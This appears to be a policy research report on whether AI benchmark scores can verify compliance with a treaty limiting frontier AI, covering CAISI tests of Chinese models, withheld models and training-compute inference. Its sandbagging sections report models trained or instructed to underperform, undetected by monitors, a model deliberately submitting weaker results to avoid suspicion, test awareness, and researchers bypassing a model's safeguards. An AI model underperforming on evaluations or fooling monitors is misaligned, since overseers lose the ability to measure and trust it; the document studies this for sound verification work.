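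More than half of the 12-point gap comes from two public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers had little time to train on it, but HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of an exam released in early 2025. If Moonshot had trained heavily on public questions, Kimi should have scored higher than 37% on HLE-Diamond. All of the weight added to private tests went to FrontierCode, which accounts for only about 3 points of the gap.

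Chinese open-weight models have also done well on some private tests. In July, Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 to Claude Fable 5's 1574 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 62.2% on the private questions of AutomationBench-AA in September, while the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.5%.

Exposure to public tests could still explain part of the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, but only a little over half the leader's score on FrontierCode. Training on public coding tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in skill, because Terminal-Bench checks whether the result works, whereas FrontierCode also assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Moonshot reported a Terminal-Bench score of 65.7%,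 slightly less than the 67.2% that Artificial Analysis measured, so it didn't exaggerate that result.

Harder tasks can widen the gap between two models' scores even if nobody has seen the questions. On the S-shaped curve that common-scale indexes use, with a slope of 1, two models one unit of capability apart might score 95% and 98% on an easy test, a gap of 3 points. On a test whose difficulty lies halfway between their capabilities, they would score 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 points.

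If Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved the 30 easier CritPt physics problems that Artificial Analysis left out, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set of 70. The gap between them would be 9 points instead of 16.

The gap also depends on how the Index weights its tests. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science together took on 30% of the Index's weight from three retired public tests and from GDP.pdf, a test on long documents that lost half its share. The two tests now account for almost 7 points of the 12-point gap. Moving 10% of the weight from Terminal-Bench-Science to Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi leads, would shrink the gap by at least 2.5 points. Neither set of weights is wrong, because no fact determines how much science should count compared with command-line work.

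An earlier pair of models followed the same pattern. In the summer, Fable 5 scored 60 on the Index and Kimi K3 scored 57. On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Kimi K3 at 44, apparently on the same version. The gap doubled from 3 points to 6 as the private share rose from 20% to 45%. But the same updates also made the programming tasks harder and replaced several tests, so this pair isn't conclusive either.

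Harder tasks and new weights probably explain more of the widening than exposure does, given how badly Kimi did on the two public tests. The two totals alone can't show which cause matters more, because tasks, weights and exposure all changed together. FrontierCode, for example, is private, difficult and new to the Index. To isolate exposure, a tester would have to give the same models public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Recalculating the Index with different weights would show how much the weights matter, but this requires each model's score on every test.

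### American tests of Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so tests that widen the open-weight gap also make the United States look further ahead. On 9 October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the smallest on record. Less than three weeks later, version 5 of the Index showed the best Chinese model 12 points behind the leader, a gap of about a fifth of the leader's score.

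The American government tests models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In CAISI's reports, how models compare also depends on the choice of tests. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model led on almost all of them, with its largest leads in software engineering and hacking. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on one set of competition mathematics problems but solved 40% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

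In spring 2026, DeepSeek's own figures made its V4 Pro model look about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented its numbers. The disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI says it chose its tests in advance rather than by their results.

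Nine of CAISI's tests allow a direct comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the report. On six of them, covering mathematics, science and one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.5 led by an average of only 4 points. On the other three it led by an average of 35:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
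| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions aren't public, which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek's model had learned from public tests. But the widest gap is on CTF-Archive, which is public. The three mathematics tests were too easy to reveal much, because both models scored at least 96% on each.

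CAISI's weighting also widens the gap. CAISI weights five subjects equally, so one hacking test counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. Averaging the nine differences by subject gives GPT-5.5 a 20-point lead, compared with 14 points if every test counts equally. CAISI's actual estimate uses item response theory and additional tests, but the same choice of weights affects it.

A similar disagreement followed the release of GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models produced similar amounts of text. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. It also trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, so PortBench's private questions explain only part of the disagreement.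 Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored about as well as the best American models, but only when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. An evaluator who didn't know about it would have underestimated the model. This is a particular risk when a government tests foreign models with tools it developed on domestic ones.

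On 16 July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a serious challenge to American companies. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was far behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also failed to write any of 41 possible exploits that would give an attacker full control, while the strongest models wrote 20 on average. The assessment covered only hacking, so it doesn't contradict the model's strong results in office work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) may explain the weak hacking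 results.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. When it published its first DeepSeek report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. In its 2026 capability tests, CAISI ran American models with some of their safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it meant the tests compared American versions that the public can't use with Chinese ones that anyone can download. Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check whether its tasks happen to suit American models.

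CAISI's estimates of the gap are still probably more reliable than the developers' own. It chose its tests in advance, ran all the models itself and published results in which Chinese models came out ahead. A Chinese official would have reason to doubt an accusation that depended on PortBench, just as an American official would with DeepSeek's choice of tests. Which estimate is used could affect whether an agreement happens, because an American government deciding how long it could pause before China caught up would arrive at two months using DeepSeek's figures and eight using CAISI's.

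## Models that are withheld or made to score low

DeepSeek chose tests that made its model look strong, as developers usually do. A developer that had secretly broken a capability limit would prefer a low score or none at all, because a high score could lead to an inspection.

Suppose a developer gains R(s) in sales, users and prestige from releasing a model that scores s. The score also gives other parties a chance p(s) of discovering a violation, which would cost the developer C. Then

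payoff(s) = R(s) − p(s) × C

No agreement limits frontier AI today, so p(s) is zero and developers benefit from higher scores. That is why they test dozens of variants and tune models for Arena. Under a limit, p(s) would be small for scores below the limit and much larger above it. If C were large, a violator would do best to score just under the limit, however capable its model was. Honest developers would also cluster there, because they would have to stop at the limit, so a monitor could not infer violations from a cluster alone.

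Inflated scores show that developers can influence rankings, but not whether they would raise or lower their scores under an agreement. Lowering a score is also easier. Raising it takes a better model, a lucky choice of variant or special training, whereas any model can give wrong answers. The main difficulty is avoiding detection, and the simplest way to do that is to withhold the model from testers.

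### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

Testers can rank only the models they can use, and for much of 2026 they couldn't use the strongest ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model, so it gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card, its standard report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it didn't make generally available.

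The table adds later dates from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, with access for about 50 partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
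| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The June order barred foreign nationals from using either one, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according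 to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to point out software flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Whether or not the order was justified, it cut off every foreign tester at once. A government that wanted to hide a violation could also cite national security to cut off foreign testers.

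A leaderboard doesn't necessarily show when public access to a model is interrupted. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score on a revised version of its Index, although the public couldn't use the model. The score presumably came from answers the company had collected earlier. When Fable 5 returned in July, a stricter filter sent harmless coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8 more often, which could lower Fable 5's score.

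### How far behind the public rankings were

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. Another 63 days passed before the public could use a comparable model, Fable 5. Public rankings were therefore 105 days behind what Anthropic was using internally.

Epoch AI measured progress of 15.5 points a year on its common-scale index, which is about 4.5 points in 105 days. That is less than the seven-point range of uncertainty Epoch gave for the leading model at the end of 2025, so a 105-day lag at the usual pace of progress might be hard to detect even after the model came out. But Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, so the rankings were missing more than 105 days' worth of normal progress.

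The estimated lag could be too long or too short. The February version was early and may have been weaker than Fable 5, which would make the true lag shorter. But Anthropic's staff may already have had something better by June.

OpenAI has published fewer dates. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, says the company had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company doesn't say when its staff first used the model, so the lag between first use and release was at least several weeks but could have been much longer.

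All these delays happened while companies were competing to release models. A violator might never release its best model, so a ranking could miss it for longer than three and a half months. In April, the earliest public evidence of the jump came from Anthropic itself, which published test results nine weeks before anyone could rank Fable 5. A company that had broken a limit would be very unlikely to publish such results.

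### Safeguards that lower a score

Even a public model can have abilities that the public can't test. When Fable 5's filters block a risky request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scores far higher on tasks such as writing exploits.

The filters also cover some work on building frontier AI, including pretraining systems and AI chip design, because Anthropic doesn't want to help less careful developers catch up. This is a sensible precaution, but monitors of an agreement to slow AI development would especially want to measure a model's skill at AI research. With only public access, they could end up measuring the older model's skill instead.

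Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* continues the practice of reporting scores for the company's generally available models with their safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise. A violator could blame safeguards for a suspiciously low score in hacking or AI research. To check that claim, a monitor would need a version without the safeguards, like the American models that CAISI tested with some safeguards switched off.

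### Can testers spot deliberate underperformance?

If an agreement made testing compulsory, a violator couldn't simply withhold its model. It might instead submit a model made to underperform on the test, a tactic researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could detect models trained to underperform. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the contest. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless a hidden trigger was present. To prove that these two sandbaggers could do better, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one task. The other three models did not sandbag, though the red team could give them odd behaviors to arouse suspicion. A "blue team" then had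 to identify the sandbaggers.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The only model it classified correctly was one of the two sandbaggers. It wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, and it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

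In a second round of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It trained a model on a correct answer to one test question and checked whether the model's other answers improved. Cedar's improved sharply, and the blue team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also withdrew its accusation against one honest model. But it became unsure about the sandbagger it had caught earlier, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the blue team would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model if it had had time for more training.

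Five models are too few to establish a detection rate. Tossing a coin for each model would do as badly as the blue team did in its first round, or worse, 19% of the time. The red team had also designed the honest models to look unusually suspicious. Still, three of the blue team's four accusations in the first round were wrong, and under an agreement each wrong accusation could have become a dispute between governments.

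A leaderboard would have less access than the blue team, which had complete copies of the models. Arena and Artificial Analysis normally receive only answers from closed models, so they can't inspect or train the models themselves. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can train them, but a violator would be unlikely to publish the weights of a model it wanted to hide.

Training on one correct example from the test in question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but examples from other tests didn't work. If inspectors could train every model this way and use the higher of its scores before and after training, they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had cheated. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward is weak evidence of sandbagging, but it is still a better estimate of what the model can do.

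It is unclear how well this remedy would work outside the experiment. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a built-in trigger may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for its own reasons, and all their tests had clear right answers. The experiment does closely match what a dishonest developer might do, since the red team trained the models to fool evaluators.

### Underperforming on instruction or unprompted

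A developer may be able to make a model underperform by instructing it to, without special training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform when instructed, without being caught even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. The AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide what it was doing. A dishonest developer could give such instructions, though the tests don't show that Astra underperforms on its own.

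Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suspects Astra may be deliberately failing at safety-related tasks it dislikes. This is one researcher's concern, not a measured result, and it would be difficult to confirm if the monitors can't detect the behaviour.

Anthropic has looked for spontaneous sandbagging in its tests of dangerous abilities. For Mythos Preview, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate errors. A researcher read the 20 most suspicious and judged that one might involve sandbagging. In that case, Mythos Preview had found the answers to a prediction task and could have submitted almost perfect results. It submitted less accurate ones because perfect results would look like cheating. According to the model's reasoning, either set would have passed.

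Anthropic doesn't consider this a typical case of sandbagging, because the model was trying to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable. But an outsider who saw only the results would have underestimated how well the model could do. Anthropic hadn't seen this pattern in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic had a model read 2,440 transcripts to check Mythos 5 for sandbagging, examined nine by hand, and found no concerning sandbagging by the final model. Of these transcripts, 740 came from the final model and the rest from a version trained not to refuse harmful requests. If the check missed nothing, finding no cases in 740 transcripts would put the rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But it may well have missed some, because reading transcripts worked poorly in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. The result is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious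 sandbagging but weak evidence against careful sandbagging.

### When a model recognises a test

To underperform only on tests, a model has to tell them apart from ordinary work, which many models can do at least some of the time. The research group Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. A model that recognises a test may still try its best, so this figure doesn't measure how often Astra underperforms on purpose.

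Test awareness is also hard to measure. Anthropic compared three measures of it in Mythos 5, two based on the model's internal activity and one on its answers to follow-up questions. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly. The model may have several kinds of awareness, or some of the measures may be mostly noise. All three gave higher readings when a scenario looked suspicious, for example when someone asked the model to buy nuclear material.

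Underperforming without also disappointing ordinary users would probably be harder on Arena than on an exam-style benchmark. Arena's prompts come from people who want an answer, so they look like ordinary chats, whereas a set of physics problems with a required answer format looks like an exam. However, Arena's chat ranking is also the one that barely separated Claude Fable 5.2 from a model nine months older.

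### Full ability is hard to measure

A monitor can't tell that a score is too low without some idea of what the model should have scored. Even honest testers often struggle to estimate that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) describes the problem at METR, which measures the length of programming tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human programmer. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

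The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which take people about 30 hours, and METR had too few harder ones to find the point at which the model would fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

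The top of METR's interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. Lee describes task length as doubling every six or seven months, so the interval covers about two years of progress. A developer could make its model look a year less advanced, and the result might still fall within the margin of error for an honest test.

Testers can also underestimate a model because of how they run it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, loses 23 points on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting. A company that sold only that setting could make its model look much weaker without training it to sandbag, and could truthfully explain the choice by saying that customers wanted faster answers.

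### What hiding a model costs

Companies have strong reasons not to hide their best models. Training is expensive, and a withheld model brings in little revenue. A company competing for customers and investors can't easily let them think it has fallen behind. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as too risky for general release, but released a comparable model with stronger safeguards only nine weeks later.

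A model is also hard to keep secret while many people are using it. By early June, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200. If the model had broken an agreement, any of these organisations could have reported it.

Weakening a popular model only for testers is difficult too. Artificial Analysis tests models through accounts that look like ordinary customer accounts, and customers run tests of their own. To look a year less advanced, a model would have to lose about 15.5 points on Epoch's index. A model that could score 50% would have to score about 4% on a test like ARC-AGI, where scores change quickly with ability, or about 22% on a test like WeirdML, where they change more slowly. Customers would probably notice if the model they paid for did that much better than its published scores. A developer that weakened the model for everyone would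 lose business to its rivals.

This protection works best for skills that many customers use. Few customers would notice if a model performed poorly at hacking or designing weapons, and developers already use safety filters to block such requests for legitimate reasons. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one of the sandbaggers hid only its hacking ability, and it was the one the blue team was still unsure about at the end.

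A company could also earn money from a weaker public model while using its best one to develop the next. That might be worth more than selling access to the best model, especially if the model greatly accelerated research. The company would still have to fund this research without revenue from its best model, and keep its employees from disclosing the model.

### Projects without customers

These pressures are much weaker for a military or state project. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need revenue from users, and secrecy laws can keep its staff from talking. Its leaders may value surprise more than a high public ranking. It has no public product for outsiders to test, so it doesn't need to deceive testers.

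A leaderboard with no sign of trouble is therefore better evidence of compliance for some developers than for others. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a commercial developer has broken the limit. Suppose also that the leaderboard would expose 60% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of honest developers. If the developer isn't flagged, the chance of a violation falls to about 4.5%. A secret state project that never releases a model wouldn't be flagged whether or not it had broken the limit, so the chance would stay at 10%.

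A company is harder to judge if it sells a public model that stays within the limit while developing a stronger one for its government. Its public scores would look normal, and because it is commercially successful, it would seem to have every reason to release its best work. A monitor would need other evidence, such as unexplained use of chips or electricity, or reports from employees or from evaluators working inside the company.

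## What a score reveals about hidden training compute

Suppose a developer releases its best model, and the model scores far higher than the developer's declared chips would suggest. If the agreement caps training compute, a monitor has to infer from the score the minimum number of operations the developer used. At any one time, reaching a given capability takes a roughly predictable amount of compute, but that amount falls every year, and published estimates of the yearly drop range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

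### Why scores and compute rise together

Developers who train bigger models on more data, without changing their methods, get better models in a fairly regular way. Ho and colleagues measured this on their common-scale index with three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

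C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. On average, k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. To estimate compute from a score, a monitor would turn the formula around:

F = e^((C − b)/k)

Small errors in k or b become large errors in F. For example, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on this scale. With its 2023 methods, OpenAI would have needed about 520 times GPT-4's compute to close that gap. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, so the multiple could be anywhere from 190 to 6,300.

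OpenAI didn't keep using its 2023 methods, and b is harder to estimate than k. Ho and colleagues estimate that b rose by about 0.30 units a year among the leading models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which adds another 0.27 units a year. Together, these roughly match the best models' observed improvement of 0.55 units a year.

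If every developer froze its training compute tomorrow, scores would probably keep rising at about half their usual speed. The estimate for b could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and at the high end, scores would rise almost as fast as usual even if every developer obeyed the freeze.

### How fast the required compute falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho has since criticised this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and dropping that assumption could make progress look as much as nine times slower.

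The formula above gives a newer estimate. If b rises by 0.297 units a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range is wide, from 1 to 50, largely because k was estimated from only twelve Llama models.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher, who is also the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, examined how little training compute later developers need to match a capability level that someone has already reached. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model.

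Scher divided the Intelligence Index into five-point steps. For each step, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median fall across levels was 16-fold. An average with weights Scher chose himself was 57-fold, which he rounded up to 60.

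The average depends heavily on one level. At 45 points, the line is fitted to six models released within seven months of 2025, and its slope implies a fall of 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average is about 25-fold, with the same weights. Scher gave an overall estimate of 20-fold instead of relying on the sixtyfold figure, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

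Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that had used a lot of compute for what they could do. Shah withdrew the claim after Scher removed both models and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and many now use compute at run time to reason at length before answering, where older models relied on training. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

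DeepSeek used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 65 points on the Index in September 2025. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match that score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests so often that current Index scores can't show whose forecast was closer.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He is wary of extrapolating from a few models. GPT-5, for example, matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, and at that pace the requirement would fall 244-million-fold in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of twofold to sixfold a year.

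Newer work hasn't settled the question. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found in October that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three well-known sources agree on threefold to fourfold. But one measured training compute, another the price of running models, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

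### Matching a 10^26 FLOP model two years later

Suppose the first model to reach some score took 10^26 FLOP to train, and two years later another developer releases a model with the same score. If the compute needed to reach that score falls by a factor of r each year, the second developer needed about 10^26/r² FLOP. The table compares the results with the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
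|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed to reach a given score falls threefold a year, the second developer must have used about eleven times the limit. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the developer could have trained the model in about three weeks on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites. Ho's best guess puts the developer's compute use exactly at the limit, so the score would not help determine whether the developer broke it.

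How much a score reveals about training compute depends heavily on when the developer achieves it. If Ho's interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 97% chance that matching the level after one year would take more than 10^24 FLOP. The chance falls to 50% after two years and 27% after three. A very quick match would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the developer used more than 10^24 FLOP, but only if the developer had no unusually good methods of its own.

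The sixtyfold row may also be too low for a small hidden project, because someone with few chips might gain much less from modern methods than the trend suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformers' advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Ho's 2024 paper implied a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scales.

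Their experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, though, and they extrapolated as far as 10^23. They also ran no experiments on better training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. The result is a good reason not to apply one yearly factor at every scale, but it doesn't give the right factor for a run of 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP.

An agreement wouldn't necessarily stop the requirement from falling. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have produced half of them. A table like the one above would therefore need regular updates even if everyone obeyed the cap.

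### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make the developer's score a poor guide to its own compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. As Ho notes, analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

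If a developer distilled a 10^26 FLOP model at the same 3% rate, its own run would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A monitor would correctly infer from the high score that somebody had once used about 10^26 FLOP, but that could have been a rival in another country, years before the agreement. Ho and colleagues left the distilled models they could identify out of their estimates, while Scher kept them because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Scher's choice seems right for a monitor as long as the developer has access to a stronger model.

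Distillation is a much better explanation for a model that matches the frontier than for one that passes it, because a distilled model normally needs a teacher at least as good as itself. If a developer released a model well ahead of every known one, a monitor would have more reason to suspect a large training run, though a new training method could also explain the lead.

A violator could also train a forbidden model in secret, distil it into a smaller one, and declare only the smaller run. Inspectors could check every operation of that run and find nothing wrong. The only clue might be that the small model performed better than its declared compute would predict, and a monitor would have trouble telling whether the cause was a hidden larger model or a new training method.

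### More capability from the same base model

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning and other methods, together called post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. A monitor who assumed that OpenAI's methods hadn't changed would have calculated that GPT-5 took 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

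The arrival of reasoning models caused the same problem across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and more run-time compute over the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

DeepSeek provided another example in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, ten points more than the April version with the same architecture. It also scored six points higher than DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes the gain to new fine-tuning, a form of post-training, but says DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it changed. The ten-point gain may have taken very little compute or a great deal,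 so the score wouldn't show whether DeepSeek had stayed under the draft treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models.

Most compute estimates don't help much here because they cover only pretraining. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to compute for the vast majority of models in his data, which ends in September 2025, but he names Grok 4 as an exception.

### Qwen 3.8 27B

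In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that can run on a home graphics card in compressed form (智东西, *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频*, 2026). It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). GLM-5.2 and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only one point higher, although they have 753 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with Qwen's 27 billion.

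It would be natural to conclude that Alibaba had matched its rivals with a tiny fraction of their compute. But the two larger models use only some of their parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Qwen 3.8 27B uses all 27 billion. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

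compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

If trained on the same amount of text, GLM-5.2 would need only 1.5 times as much compute as the Qwen model. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need only 1.8 times as much, although it is 59 times as large as the Qwen model.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.8 27B. Scher estimated 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP for an earlier Alibaba model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which implies roughly 40 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8 27B on as much text, the run took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times what the draft treaty allows, even though the model fits on a laptop.

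The score might reflect even more training compute than that. 智东西 describes the model as compressing the abilities of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. If Alibaba did this by distillation, the flagship's training also contributed to the score.

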